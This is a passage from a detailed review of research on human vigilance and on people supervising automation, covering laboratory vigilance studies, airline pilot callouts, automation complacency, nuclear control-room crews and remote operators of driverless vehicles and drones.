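Raja Parasuraman then proposed that sensitivity falls only when events come quickly and people have to compare each one with a memory of what is normal. In a 1979 experiment, some participants listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise and could judge each burst on its own. Others heard a series of tones and listened for one slightly louder than the rest, so they had to remember the usual loudness. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Hits and false alarms fell in every group, but sensitivity fell only among people comparing loudness at the faster rate.

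In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 studies and found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of them, including many that did not fit Parasuraman's description. The average effect size was 0.73, so the fall was about three-quarters as large as the typical random variation in scores. Pace still mattered a great deal. In tasks like judging loudness from memory, the predicted effect rose from about zero at the slowest rate to 1.0 at the fastest.

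David Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek challenged this evidence in 2016. They pointed out that many modern tasks are so easy or so short that people make hardly any false alarms, so becoming more cautious cannot reduce them much. If hits fall from 90 to 75 per cent while false alarms stay at 1 per cent, the formula gives a drop in d′ from 3.6 to 3.0, even if the observer has only become more cautious. To test this, they asked people to respond to words for four-legged animals. One group also saw words for creatures without four legs and sometimes responded to them by mistake, so false alarms had room to fall. When the researchers compared only the four-legged animals with these similar words, people had become more cautious but no less sensitive.

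Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had ignored much of the earlier research, and Klein and Feltmate agree. The objection has merit, because Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell in tasks that mostly produced many false alarms.

More recent analyses allow for lapses, in which an observer briefly stops attending to the task. Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani (2021) used signals of varying strength and compared responses early and late in the task. A more cautious observer needs a stronger signal before responding, a less sensitive one is worse at telling strong signals from weak ones, and one who isn't paying attention misses even obvious signals. McCarley and Yamani found evidence that observers became more cautious, less sensitive and more prone to lapses. But when Rafael Román-Caballero and colleagues (2022) applied the same method to data from a large study, the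 apparent loss of sensitivity disappeared and they found more lapses instead.

Growing caution is therefore the best-supported change. Lapses probably explain some of what earlier researchers took for lost sensitivity, though perhaps not in fast, difficult tasks. Klein and Feltmate want the comparison of tasks repeated using methods that avoid these errors. Many experiments can't contribute to that comparison. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025), in *Beyond detection rate*, point out that hit rates alone cannot separate sensitivity from criterion and that common tasks produce too few false alarms to measure either reliably. Another 2025 review, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, also finds that researchers rely too much on hit rates.

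Becoming more cautious may also be sensible. Suppose that only 10 of 1,000 stops involve a stuck car. The operator's original criterion produces 9 correct reports and 99 false ones, while the stricter criterion produces 7 or 8 correct reports and about 30 false ones. In 1978 Angus Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people tend at first to overestimate how common signals are, then respond less often as they learn the true rate. Researchers may have encouraged this because, as Teichner noted, practice sessions usually contained far more signals than the test. Some of the classic decline may therefore come from people learning how rare signals are, which an experienced operator already knows.

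### Airline pilots calling out altitudes

Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, studied people doing a monitoring job they knew well. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, in a full-motion simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Another airline pilot, working for the experimenters, flew the aircraft while the participants monitored two arrivals and one approach, each lasting about 16 minutes. The participants had to call out as the aircraft neared assigned altitudes. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked whether they were thinking about the flight or something else.

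The pilots missed 35 of 142 callouts, or 25 per cent, and only one pilot made them all. These calls were required on every flight, and the pilots knew an experimenter was sitting behind them.

Casner and Schooler found no significant decline from the first callout of a flight to the third. They suggest that the pilots never watched long enough without interruption to wear themselves out. But with only 47 or 48 callouts at each point, the study couldn't reliably detect a drop of 10 percentage points, and the average loss Teichner found after 15 minutes was only about half that. The result therefore doesn't show that experienced pilots avoid the decline.

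The evidence on distraction is stronger. When a callout was due, pilots who were only monitoring made it 93 times out of 113 (82 per cent). Those who were talking to air traffic control or the other pilot, or operating the aircraft's systems, made it 11 times out of 26 (42 per cent). These interruptions were part of the job, and the pilots apparently did not arrange them to avoid the callouts.

Pilots also reported unrelated thoughts 36 per cent of the time, rising to 43 per cent when they had nothing else to do. The effect of these thoughts depended on the phase of flight. During arrivals, when altitudes follow one another with hardly a pause, pilots made 68 per cent of the callouts that came just before a report of unrelated thoughts, compared with 91 per cent when their thoughts were on the flight. During the approach the pattern reversed, and they made 92 per cent of callouts when their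 thoughts were unrelated and 70 per cent when they were on the flight. The approach had more gaps while the crew waited for instructions, and the pilots did most of their daydreaming in those gaps. Casner and Schooler take this as circumstantial evidence that pilots have some control over when their minds wander.

They link 23 of the 35 misses to these causes. Nine occurred during other tasks, eight alongside unrelated thoughts and six alongside both, which leaves 12 unexplained. But some of those 23 would probably have happened anyway. Pilots with no other task missed 18 per cent of their callouts, so about five of the 15 misses during other tasks would be expected even without those tasks. The link with unrelated thoughts is weaker still, because pilots could be asked about their thoughts up to two minutes after the callout.

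Being the designated monitor seemed to make pilots less involved. When the automation was flying, the pilot in charge of it and the pilot monitoring had much the same work to do, but the pilot in charge reported unrelated thoughts 21 per cent of the time and the monitoring pilot 41 per cent. Daydreaming was at least as common early in the flight as later, which fits the idea that experienced people know from the start how seldom they will be needed.

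### How far this applies to remote operators

Participants in Mackworth's clock test only had to watch one pointer. Real monitoring jobs are seldom like that, and observers in nuclear control rooms found the rooms noisy. Remote operators also answer calls, write reports and deal with other vehicles. Casner and Schooler's results suggest that these tasks may break up a long watch, but that operators will miss things during the interruptions. Some remote work is still close to the clock test, since people in long drone simulations become bored.

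The signals also differ in how long they last. A skip of the clock hand is over in a second, whereas an operator who looks away for ten seconds can still find a stuck car. Klein and Feltmate report in their history that Broadbent had concluded by 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays on. A persistent alarm should therefore avoid much of this decline, if the system recognises the fault. The clock test is a better guide to faults that the vehicle does not detect, especially brief ones, such as a car edging over a lane line and back.

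The laboratory watchers mostly worked alone, and a colleague might notice what one person misses. But Casner and Schooler mention a discouraging case from aviation. In 2013 an airliner crashed at San Francisco after slowing to an unsafe speed on its approach. None of the four pilots in the cockpit noticed the falling airspeed on an instrument directly in front of them.

The findings of Teichner and Mackworth also don't show how an operator performs in the seventh hour of a night shift, when lack of sleep may matter more than time on watch. In the simple tasks that Teichner analysed, the decline was complete within an hour, and Mackworth's longest session lasted two hours.

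*Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to track such effects outside the laboratory. Bosch and colleagues tested 14 professional train drivers in a simulator and 6 on real trains, before and after an hour-long memory task designed to tire them. Breathing and heart rhythm changed as expected in both settings, but behavioural measures showed no clear sign of fatigue. With so few drivers, that is weak evidence that their performance held up. The paper also cites earlier work showing that drivers can keep operating a vigilance device correctly out of habit when they are no longer properly alert.

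The largest difference is how rare the events are. Mackworth's participants saw a signal every minute or two, while a remote operator may wait days for a serious fault. In the laboratory, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so operators might do worse than Mackworth's participants. But no experiment of this kind has come close to such low rates, and one would be hard to run. With one event per shift, researchers would need about 100 shifts to estimate a detection rate of 75 per cent to within nine percentage points.

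## Experiments on people supervising automation

In Mackworth's clock test, people had to catch every signal themselves, whereas someone supervising a machine usually has to catch only what it misses. Suppose a driverless car's software detects 95 of every 100 problems and alerts the operator. The operator then has to spot the other five during many hours of normal driving. Better software makes those cases rarer, and each month without one gives the operator more reason to attend to something else.

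The operator may stop checking the car, as the SEEV model predicts, or keep checking it but understand less of what it is doing, as Endsley's account of passive processing predicts. Experiments have found both, though not in every kind of task.

### Malfunctions that an automatic monitor missed

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people complete four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which participants were supposed to notice.

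For some participants, the automated routine always detected the same share of malfunctions, either high or low. For the others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants with the constant routine were much worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed than those with the varying one. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence that complacency affects performance.

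When monitoring was the only task, the difference disappeared, and people caught the routine's misses very efficiently whether or not its reliability varied. An ordinary vigilance decrement doesn't easily explain this, because Mackworth's participants had nothing to do but watch and still got worse. People seem instead to have been choosing where to direct their attention. Tracking goes wrong within moments if nobody attends to it, while a routine that has behaved the same way for 20 minutes seems safe to leave alone. When a routine keeps changing, people have regular reason to check it.

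Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki's objection applies here, since a missed malfunction doesn't show how often the person looked at the gauges, or how often they should have. The people with the varying routine did the same manual tasks and caught more malfunctions, so the others probably had some attention to spare. But the extra checking may have made their tracking worse, in which case neither group was obviously making a mistake.

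A remote operator who only watches one vehicle resembles the participants who only monitored, while one who is also writing a report and guiding a second car round a parked lorry resembles those who missed more failures. The experiment may overestimate how well both operators would detect failures, because it presented them repeatedly. Merlo and colleagues found in 2000 that people often miss the first failure of an automatic aid and do better on later ones, and a remote operator may see only one serious failure in months.

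Evidence from partly automated cars, whose drivers must keep watching the road, is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, report that some studies found drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on, and some found their workload was about the same as in manual driving.

### Understanding less with nothing else to do

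Endsley and Kiris gave their participants only a navigation task, so competition from other tasks can't explain what they found. They compared five arrangements. In the first, people made every decision alone. In the next three, an expert system offered advice, acted if the person agreed, or acted unless the person vetoed it. In the fifth, the system made and carried out every decision.

Automation lowered people's comprehension, the second level of situation awareness, but not their perception. They could still report what was on the screen, but they understood less well what it meant for the task. When the system failed, people who had left more of the decisions to it generally took longer to decide for themselves. Intermediate levels of automation did less harm than full automation. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss of comprehension to passive processing, because people who had simply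 stopped looking should have done worse at perception too.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 follow-up by Endsley and Kaber, complicates this. It used a task in which the situation kept changing and compared more ways of dividing the work. Situation awareness tended to be higher with more automation, self-rated workload was also higher, and recovery from failures showed almost no overall trend. Awareness might have improved because automation freed attention that people then used to understand the situation. But people in the navigation experiment had just as much freedom to do that, and they understood less. The effect evidently depends on the task in ways the passive-processing account does not specify.

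People can also become more aware without returning to active control. In *Buzz Buzz*, Pandey (2021) had people play the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated self-driving car. Some of them felt vibrations that conveyed what was happening on the road. They looked up at the road less often than people without the vibrations, so they would have seemed less aware from eye-tracking data alone, but they answered more questions about the situation correctly. They also seemed to play the game just as well.

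That result supports Norman's view that poor feedback causes much of the problem. The test was limited, though, because the vibrations conveyed the same kinds of events that the questions covered, and participants did not have to take over the car. Someone who knows a vehicle is approaching may still be slow to steer round it.

Taking a task back from automation may itself be demanding. *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences* (Rowan, 2023) reports three experiments, each with 40 people, on a computer simulation of several simultaneous tasks. Workload stayed raised for a time after a task switched between manual and automatic control. The switch may therefore cause some of the delay seen after automation fails, even in people who knew what was going on.

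### Telling operators to take part

In these experiments, people did less because more of the task was automated. Idaszak and Hulin (1989), in *Active Participation in Highly Automated Systems*, instead kept the automation the same and changed what they told people about their role. They put 112 male students in pairs at a simulated process plant, where each student looked after 12 or 13 components whose values affected one another. A drifting component first reached a limit, then went out of range and set off an alarm if nobody adjusted it in time. A nature film played throughout to give bored operators something else to look at.

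Idaszak and Hulin told the active group to learn the rules connecting the components and to make adjustments before an alarm went off. They told the passive group that the computer was applying the rules, that alarms would signal any deviation, and that they did not need to watch the screen all the time.

The active group noticed limits after 6.7 seconds on average, compared with 8.8 seconds for the passive group. The active group also noticed alarms sooner, after 3.1 seconds compared with 4.8. In a 42-point quiz on the film, the active group scored 11.9 and the passive group 24.6.

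The passive students had permission to ignore the limits, so their slowness there proves little. The alarms are better evidence because both groups were supposed to respond to them, and the passive group was still 1.7 seconds slower. A control centre that tells its staff the car will alert them if it needs them should expect similarly slow responses to those alerts.

The active group paid closer attention but showed little more knowledge of the plant. When the students drew their part of the plant from memory, the active group remembered about one more component value than the passive group, a difference that could have been due to chance. Idaszak and Hulin suggest that a drawing may be the wrong way to test what a person controlling a plant knows.

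During a second watch, some of the plant's components stopped responding to adjustments, and the students had to trace the fault through a diagram of the connections. According to the report's abstract, active participation improved diagnosis, but the detailed results are much weaker. Active students who could talk to their partner while diagnosing gave the most plausible answers, and passive students who could talk gave the least plausible. This pattern was not statistically significant, and the active students who talked also took the longest.

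The experiment also bears on Norman's idea that conversation keeps a crew in the loop. Idaszak and Hulin told half the pairs to talk continuously while they monitored the plant. Those pairs noticed alarms more slowly and remembered fewer component values, although talking seemed to help active students make adjustments faster. Nearly all of the active students' conversation was about the plant, with about 106 relevant statements per pair compared with 50 for passive pairs. But these students had to keep talking, even about the film if necessary, so they are a poor model of a first officer who speaks up at the right moment.

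### Eighteen experiments combined

Individual experiments on supervision are usually small, and they vary in how much of the task they automate. In 2014 the engineering psychologist Linda Onnasch, with Christopher Wickens and others, combined 18 of them to find out what happens as the degree of automation rises. They divided a task into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They counted automation as greater if it extended to a later stage as well as the earlier ones, or if it left the person less say within a stage.

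In a remote control centre, software at the first stage might alert the operator to a stopped car. At the second it might work out that roadworks are blocking the lane. At the third it would propose a path round them, and at the fourth it would drive that path.

The experiments used such different measures that Onnasch and colleagues compared only rankings. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and counted how often the two rankings agreed. Kendall's tau, the measure they used, is in its simplest form

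τ = (C − D) / N

where C is the number of pairs of conditions that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and N is the total number of pairs. Four conditions make six pairs. If the more automated condition gives a worse result in five of them and a better one in the sixth, τ = (1 − 5)/6 = −0.67. A value of −1 would mean that every increase in automation made the result worse.

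| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better routine performance and somewhat lower workload, but also with poorer situation awareness and worse performance when the automation failed. Wickens had named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

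The benefit is much better established than the costs. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, rose in two and did not change in four. Onnasch and colleagues tested for effects only in the direction they expected, and got p-values of about 0.03 for performance after a failure and just under 0.05 for awareness. Testing in both directions would double these to about 0.06 and 0.10, which most researchers would not call significant. But Onnasch and colleagues counted every non-significant difference as a tie, which probably hid some real effects because many of the experiments were small.

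Another weakness of the awareness figure is that the experiments measured awareness in very different ways, so Onnasch and colleagues combined direct measures, such as SAGAT questions, with indirect ones. The indirect measures counted certain mistakes, such as following wrong advice without noticing, as signs of lost awareness. This comes close to the circular argument John Flach warned about.

Seven of the experiments reported both awareness and performance after a failure. With more automation, both got worse in three experiments, neither got worse in three, and only performance got worse in one. This supports a connection between the two, but seven experiments can't show that one causes the other.

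Onnasch and colleagues most emphasized the step from automation that interprets information to automation that chooses an action. In experiments that compared automation on either side of this step, the average τ between degree of automation and performance after a failure was −0.90, meaning that more automation generally went with worse performance. They suggest that people remember a situation better when they decide for themselves what to do. An operator who only approves the software's path round the roadworks would miss that benefit.

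The explanation is plausible and agrees with Endsley and Kiris's, but the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments that crossed that boundary measured manual performance after a failure, and Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey had worked on both. The result is a good reason to test the boundary again before using it to design a control centre.

The combined results also don't support the simple rule readers had taken from Endsley and Kiris, that a medium amount of automation is best. Onnasch and colleagues found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without risk.

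### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

The participants in 14 of the 18 experiments were students. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues later acknowledged in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the lack of professionals doing realistic work was an obvious drawback. Three of the experiments used experts and had similar results, but three are too few to show that expertise makes no difference.

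*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the effect in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear plant's whole control room. Eight licensed crews carried out realistic procedures with a computer system that guided them through the steps. Each crew worked once without automation and once at each of three degrees of it. At higher degrees, the crews' situation awareness improved, their handling of faults did not get worse, and their workload did not change in the way the theory predicted.

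Wickens and colleagues replied that the lumberjack effect is about what happens when the automation itself gives bad advice or stops. In this case, the computerised procedures went on working, and the fault was a valve in the plant that did not close. Good automation might well help a crew deal with such a fault.

The distinction matters for remote vehicles because both kinds of trouble occur. If a car has a flat tyre and its software reports it correctly, the operator can rely on the software while dealing with the tyre. If the software has mistaken a cloud of exhaust for a wall, the operator has to realise that the software is wrong. The nuclear result is somewhat reassuring about problems the software reports correctly, but it is little evidence about how well operators handle the software's own mistakes.

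The awareness measure was also unusual. After each scenario, operators judged whether each of eight plant readings was important. Wickens and colleagues object that somebody can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. By the end of a scenario, a crew may also have worked out what they had not understood when the valve stuck. Both problems make the improvement hard to interpret. SAGAT would have tested whether operators knew the valve's state at the time, but it is awkward to stop a full control-room exercise to question the crew.

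Eight crews is a very small sample for showing that something has no effect. In a simple comparison of two conditions, it would give a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was about 1.15 times its standard deviation across crews. Automation could therefore have done considerable harm without the experiment detecting it. A valve also stayed open in every scenario, so from the second one onwards the crews had good reason to suspect another. Because the study did not measure routine performance, it could not show whether automation had benefits to weigh against any harm.

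The crews reported more trouble with being out of the loop at higher degrees of automation, and the trend was statistically reliable. Jamieson and Skraaning gave it little weight because performance had not changed. Self-ratings are weak evidence of awareness, but people usually overrate their own awareness, so experienced operators' reports of feeling less involved are harder to dismiss. The crews may also have kept up their performance by working around the problem, which they might not manage on a busier day.

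Jamieson and Skraaning kept to their sceptical conclusion in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and saw no reason to disregard results that show no effect. They suspect that any effect outside the laboratory is too small to matter. In an earlier exchange with Kaber, they had argued that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind and not just in degree, so nobody should expect results with simple tasks to predict work in a control room. If they are right, their own result is also harder to apply to someone supervising 30 taxis.

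Unlike the students, the crews had years of training, knew how the plant behaved and worked as a team, and their automation guided them through a procedure. They also had no competing task, like the people in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment who only monitored the automation and caught failures very well. The nuclear result may therefore show how skilled people perform when they can give automation their full attention, not that skilled people are immune to its drawbacks.

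Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave 20 experienced air traffic controllers software that warned of aircraft on conflicting courses. Their experiment is a useful comparison because the aid itself failed. When the software worked, the controllers did better with it than without it. When it was unreliable, they did somewhat worse than by hand, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. The unreliable condition always came last, so practice may have hidden some of the harm.

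These studies of professionals don't settle how much automation impairs the people supervising it. They are too small to rule out a serious effect, and they don't show that a licensed operator would be impaired as much as a student who learned the task that morning. The simpler experiments give reason to take the problem seriously, especially where people had other work to do or had handed over the decision itself. The question is becoming more pressing in nuclear power, too. *A Level-of-Automation Testbed for Nuclear Power Plants* (2025) describes an economic need to consider more automation in the advanced reactors nearing deployment. A fair test there would have the automation itself go wrong, once and without warning, while the crew had something else to do.

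## Simulator studies of people supervising remote vehicles

The nuclear crews worked in the control room of the plant they ran, and even the students had watched their simulated systems from the start. A remote operator may connect to a car in the middle of a problem, see the street only through its cameras, and be supervising several other vehicles. Simulator studies have examined each of these difficulties, but rarely together.

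### Joining a scene late

In an unfamiliar traffic scene, people work out where the cars are sooner than how fast they are going. Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane road, lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was going compared with their own. Their accuracy in placing the cars stopped improving at clip lengths of about 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds. An operator could therefore know where every car is without knowing which one is about to cut in.

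In *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, Mutzenich (2022) tested a task closer to remote assistance by asking 52 licensed drivers to decide what a stopped car should do next. They watched 60 videos of 29 seconds each, which she had filmed from the roof of a parked car at blocked lanes, closed gates, dead ends and temporary signs. As soon as they knew the answer, they pressed a key for forward, left, right or reverse. They watched half the videos in a headset, turning their heads to look around, and the other half on a monitor, using a mouse to drag the view.

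Decisions took 20 per cent less time with the headset than with the monitor. Mutzenich also reports that people were more than twice as likely to be right with the headset, which probably means that the odds of being right more than doubled. If 80 per cent of answers on the monitor were right, for example, doubling the odds would raise the figure to 89 per cent. The headset showed about 90 degrees of the scene at once and the monitor about 60, so the advantage may have come from the wider view, from being able to look around more easily, or from both.

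Mutzenich's team had filmed 90 videos and discarded 22 because the right answer was debatable, so the drivers saw fairly clear cases. Discarding the others made scoring possible, but a car's software is likely to need help with just such scenes, which four researchers had found debatable even without time pressure. The drivers also became slightly faster over each run of 30 videos, and a real operator may not get a run of similar problems to warm up on.

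In an earlier and much smaller study, Mutzenich had ten people watch driving videos and describe aloud what was happening and what could happen next. They moved back and forth between the two. This suggests that Endsley's levels are a better guide to what operators need to know than to the order in which they work it out.

Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2024), in *Human‑centered design and evaluation of a workplace for the remote assistance*, timed requests for help from start to finish. Their 34 participants had the engineering or technician qualifications that German law required of a "technical supervisor", its term for this kind of remote operator. At a workstation with seven screens, they took six to eight seconds to accept a request. They then took an average of 33 seconds to confirm that a puddle reflecting some buildings was not an obstacle, 51 seconds to draw a path round a parked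 vehicle, and 46 seconds to choose a new route when a road was closed. A whole call therefore took 40 seconds to a minute.

Participants knew what was wrong and what to do about it because the experimenter had already guided them through all three scenarios. An operator seeing the puddle for the first time would probably take longer. The length of the video clips also affected the times. Scholtz's operators, who dealt with vehicles driving off-road, took 29 to 162 seconds just to orient themselves.

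A slow start matters more if the car is still moving, because the person taking control doesn't have an extra half-minute. The German rules behind Schrank and colleagues' workstation required the car to bring itself to a safe stop before anyone intervened, so the same delay would hold up passengers and traffic but should not cause a crash.

### Delay and restricted views

Delay mainly affects people who steer from a distance. Stefan Neumeier and colleagues (2019) had 28 people drive in a simulator with different amounts of delay and found that about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse.

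Tests with two real vehicles in Switzerland produced a much higher figure. In *When no one is behind the wheel*, the project's leaders told Sauvain that remote drivers could steer through a slalom and park without losing much precision at delays of up to 850 milliseconds. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds, they could still manoeuvre the vehicles but had to concentrate harder.

Speed probably explains much of the difference. The Swiss vehicles went no faster than 6 kilometres an hour, so they moved at most 1.4 metres in 850 milliseconds. At 50 kilometres an hour a vehicle would move almost 12 metres in that time, and the driver would be steering by an image taken about three car lengths back. The Swiss team intended this kind of driving only for freeing a stuck vehicle at walking pace. Their tests also concerned handling, not awareness. A driver who has to concentrate harder on steering presumably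 has less attention left for a child on the pavement, but the slalom could not test this.

The effects of a restricted view are harder to determine, partly because an extra camera gives the operator one more thing to watch. In an online experiment with 96 people, Mutzenich showed driving videos with and without a rear-view picture, and with and without sound, then asked questions about the scene. People did worse when they had the rear view. But none of the questions concerned anything visible behind the car, such as a motorcycle coming up to overtake, so the experiment could show whether the rear view distracted people but not whether it helped them.

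The evidence on headsets is also mixed. Mutzenich cites a 2020 experiment in which Georg and colleagues asked people whether it was safe for a car to continue its journey. Sharper video made their decisions more accurate, but a headset gave no significant advantage over ordinary monitors. In 2018, Georg and colleagues had people drive a real test vehicle remotely, and those wearing a headset still had several collisions in narrow streets. Mutzenich found a clear benefit from headsets, but the car was stationary and people chose from four answers, which is very different from steering a moving car past a parked van.

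### Fan-out

The time each call takes limits how many vehicles one person can look after. Fan-out is the number that one operator can in principle handle, an idea that Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich introduced for robots in 2003. In its usual form,

FO = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long a vehicle runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then has to spend on it.

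Suppose each car in a fleet runs for 9 minutes alone and then needs 1 minute of help. While one car is running, the operator can help nine others for a minute each. Adding the first car makes ten:

9 / 1 + 1 = 10

This assumes that the operator understands the scene as soon as the call arrives. If it takes 30 seconds to build up awareness each time, every call lasts a minute and a half:

9 / 1.5 + 1 = 7

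The operator can now supervise seven cars instead of ten, although the cars are as capable as before. Thirty seconds is fairly optimistic, since Scholtz's operators needed about that long when they knew the cause. They took 162 seconds when they didn't, which would lengthen each call to 3.7 minutes and reduce fan-out to 3.4, or three cars in practice.

Even seven is an upper limit, because the formula assumes that no two cars need help at the same time. If running times and helping times vary at random around their averages, as simple queueing models assume, calls will sometimes overlap. With ten cars, 9 minutes of running and 1 minute of help, each call would then wait about two minutes on average for the operator, even if the operator needed no time to build awareness.

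One obstacle can also stop several cars at once. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) describes a simulation in which automated cars reach roadworks on a three-lane road. When several cars need help, their requests arrive together, and the operator has 120 seconds to deal with them. A car that waits too long causes a traffic jam in its lane. The Swiss project leaders expect that one person could monitor several vehicles but assist or drive only one at a time.

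Mary Cummings and P. J. Mitchell later extended the formula to include the time a vehicle spends waiting, either in the queue or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Someone has to keep watching the fleet to notice such a vehicle, and the original formula doesn't include time for that. The original formula works best for cars that reliably report their own problems.

### How many vehicles people manage

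Simulations have produced very different limits on how many vehicles one operator can handle. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compared the largest number of vehicles that operators had handled effectively in earlier experiments. The aircraft or missiles kept themselves stable in every experiment, but the operators' remaining work varied a great deal.

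| What the operator still had to do | Vehicles |
|---|---|
| Navigate and search without help | 1 |
| The same, with an autopilot or automatic alerts | 2 |
| Mostly approve or veto the computer's plans | 4 to 5 |
| Set goals for search munitions that coordinated the details themselves | 8 |
| Manage the mission of cruise missiles that flew themselves | 12 |

The trend is plausible, but the numbers are rough. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to experiments that Cummings and others had designed to answer different questions. "Effectively" usually meant that an expert observer found the performance acceptable. The two highest figures come from one-way weapons, which leave little time to intervene.

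Acceptable overall performance can also hide serious errors. In one of the experiments with unmanned combat aircraft, operators became so used to the computer's proposals being right that they approved them automatically, and under higher automation they attacked more non-targets. Automation had let them handle more aircraft partly because they checked less.

People may perform best when supervising fewer vehicles than the maximum they can handle. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues modeled performance in one simulated combat mission, accounting for fuel, missed targets and delays. Their model predicted that a person would perform best with two to four aircraft and significantly worse with more than about five.

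*Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), an experiment at Coventry University, separated watching vehicles from helping them. The 24 participants watched between three and nine simulated cars in a suburb modelled on Coventry. They didn't steer or advise the cars, and only decided when to hand one over to a separate remote operator. Their situation awareness was highest with five cars, and they monitored best with five to seven. With only three, they tended to hand over cars that didn't need help.

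The result for nine cars is unclear. According to the paper's abstract, people could cope with temporary surges of up to nine cars without a significant loss of performance. But a Coventry University press release, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance dropped considerably at nine. Both statements could be true if the drop was large but varied too much among the 24 participants to be statistically significant. In that case, the lack of a significant effect would be a poor reason to give anyone nine cars.

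The participants were experienced drivers but had done little monitoring, and they took 13 seconds on average to respond. A car at 30 miles an hour covers about 175 metres in that time. Someone watching a fleet who takes this long to respond can get help to a car that has stopped or is behaving oddly, but can't be relied on to prevent a collision. The press release nevertheless concludes that one person can "safely monitor" up to five vehicles.

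The needless handovers with three cars fit theories that a person can have too little to do. Researchers at Coventry University suggest that participants became over-alert. Participants may instead have lowered their threshold for reporting a problem because they had time to study every hesitation. If they were over-alert, they may need more work, but if their threshold was too low, they may just need to see more examples of cars recovering without help.

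In a Swedish simulator study, 15employees of the truck maker Scania, most of whom worked on automated or remotely operated vehicles, each supervised ten automated trucks travelling between two freight hubs. They tried to keep the trucks evenly spaced. They also had to approve a route round a bathtub lying in the road, and move to a steering wheel to drive one truck through a puddle and another to a loading bay. Sessions lasted about an hour and a half. Participants rated their workload, talked through what they were doing and gave interviews afterwards, but the study did not test their situation awareness.

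Several participants thought they could easily watch ten trucks if nothing else was going on, but several missed incoming alarms. Participants worried about problems in more than one truck at once, and some expected the job to become boring. To the researchers' surprise, they found it natural to switch between watching and driving. They found driving to the loading bay stressful, mainly because the narrow view made it hard to tell what was around the truck.

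Roadworks slowed the trucks without setting off an alarm, so participants had to work out the cause from a growing delay on the vehicle list, and they found it harder to diagnose. Ten trucks may therefore be too many to supervise when problems don't set off alarms, even if that number is manageable when they do.

Schrank and colleagues tested the effect of extra work more directly by adding an artificial task. While helping the car, participants heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one or, in a harder version, the one before that. The task stood in for other demands, such as a second vehicle. On the SART questionnaire, which was scored from −5 to 13, awareness averaged 7.6 without the task and 6.0 with the harder version. Schrank and colleagues conclude that participants still had sufficient awareness.

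The questionnaire can't establish that, because no particular SART score counts as sufficient. The score also includes demand on attention, which the digits were meant to create, so it could have fallen even if participants understood the traffic as well as before. A better test would have had the car occasionally suggest something wrong, such as driving on when the "puddle" was really an obstacle, and recorded who noticed.

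The digit task had little effect on speed. Participants took an average of 43 seconds to complete a request without digits, 41 with the easier version and 47 with the harder one. But the requests without digits always came first, so practice may have hidden some of the slowdown. Digits are also unlikely to be confused with a street scene, whereas an operator handling two stopped cars at similar junctions could remember a fact about one car and apply it to the other.

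The type of vehicle matters as well as the number. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026), 18 students and researchers at Cranfield University watched for hazards around one automated car or one drone. Up to three other vehicles converged on it, and participants reported how many there were, where they were and in what order they came. They then rated their awareness on SART and their workload on another questionnaire.

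When participants had only the screens to go by, their awareness scores averaged 21.3 for the car and 16.0 for the drone, and their workload was higher with the drone. But the drone's scene was also more complicated, with hazards coming from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions on the ground for the car, so the experiment doesn't show that flying itself caused the difference. Most of the difference in awareness scores arose because participants rated the drone task as more demanding (5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.9). Their ratings of their own understanding fell less, from 5.0 to 4.3.

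Wang and colleagues analysed only participants' ratings of their own awareness, not their reports of the hazards, which could have shown whether they really knew less about the drone's surroundings. The ratings need checking because people rated their awareness higher with the screens off, when only a vibrating vest indicated where the hazards were, than with the screens on and no vest. The vest may have helped them locate hazards, but they couldn't see the rest of the scene, so they can't have known more about it.

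### Four hours with little to do

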